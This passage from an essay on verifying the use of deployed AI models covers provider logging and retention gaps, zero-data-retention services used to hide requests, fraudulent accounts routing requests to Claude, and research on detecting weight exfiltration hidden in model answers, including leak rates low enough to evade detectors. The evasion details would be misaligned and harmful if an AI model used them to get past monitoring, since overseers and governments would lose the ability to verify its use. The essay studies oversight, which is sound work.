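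Like WhatsApp, an AI provider may not want to reveal how it detects misuse. But a smuggler would learn very little about those methods from a report that, for example, the provider closed 40 accounts for weapons work and found six of them through random reviews.

### Where the provider cannot look

The scheme depends on requests passing through a provider that keeps records. Many requests don't, and a user banned by one provider can switch to a model whose use isn't recorded.

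A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At his request, the part that writes intelligence files on individuals did not require a warrant. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system runs on its owner's computers with a local AI model, so the ban did not affect it. The Yemeni group had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline. In both cases, Anthropic could stop helping but could not take back what it had already provided.

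Open-weight models create this problem from the start, unless the user rents one from a cloud company that keeps logs. Users can also retrain these models to remove their built-in refusals.

Even hosted models may leave few records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. The supercomputer safeguard plans required records to be kept for two years. By the end of a six-month project, most of the evidence could therefore be gone, unless the provider saves suspicious conversations for longer. OpenAI also lets approved customers choose "zero data retention", which protects trade secrets and medical records but leaves nothing to review later. The chikungunya platform used a service of this kind to hide its users' requests, and its users kept reaching Claude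 that way after the bans.

Sometimes the provider is the suspect. Anthropic says Moonshot, one of the companies it had accused of copying Claude, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering. One of them, probably linked to the Chinese army, was analyzing camera footage of a person under surveillance. Outsiders can't check this accusation either. If it is accurate, an inspector who relied on Moonshot's description of its service would not have known which model was running.

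A provider might also hide misuse by a valuable customer or its own government, or avoid looking for it. NSO, for example, had a commercial reason to do so.

### Research on verifying deployed models

Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI have to assume that a provider or its government may lie. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A provider's log helps only with checking the declared uses.

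Six kinds of evidence have been proposed for checking AI use after access is granted. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The sensors would work somewhat like the material balance for chemicals. Inspectors would rerun part of the declared work to confirm that it was genuine, then check whether all the declared work accounted for the electricity the data centre had used. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence. These need little new technology, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

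Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. They also limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, so one customer designing a rocket would use far too little computing power to be noticed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a narrower system that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The records would be raw evidence of what the chips did, and inspectors would decide whether the work was allowed.

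Monitoring a deployed model also requires knowing about every copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. A thief who controls the server could still get the weights out by hiding pieces of them in the model's ordinary answers.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect the theft of model weights. A verifier checks whether the model could have produced the server's answers, allowing for the small random differences that occur when a computer repeats the same calculation. They tested the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

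*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a running score that the verifier can check after every answer. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts. This solves, for servers, the problem of small false-alarm rates adding up over many requests. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught the cruder attacks but missed some careful ones that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of one). At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit password would take fewer than 9,000.

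These methods could reveal that a server wasn't running the model its owner claimed, but not whether a customer was using the model for an unauthorized purpose.

Researchers who have assessed the whole field have drawn cautious conclusions. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and found that companies already sell the basic technology for 15. He judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising mechanisms but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest levels, including short-notice inspections and monitoring for active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." These are all expert judgements, and nobody has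 yet tried the methods against a government determined to cheat.

### What another government would need

Suppose the Japanese government wanted to rely on an American provider's statement that no customer had used its model for chemical weapons work. It would need the results of tests with planted accounts, to know how much misuse the provider's reviewers miss. It would also need a list of the services that keep no logs, and the right to have its own experts, or an auditor both governments trust, choose accounts at random and read their records. The provider would have to keep those records for longer than 30 days.

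American law or a secrecy order might prevent the provider from disclosing some cases, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on what the provider could share. Japan would also need to confirm that the provider had shown it every server running the model, and would have to rely on the untested methods above, whistleblowers, or its own intelligence gathering to do so.
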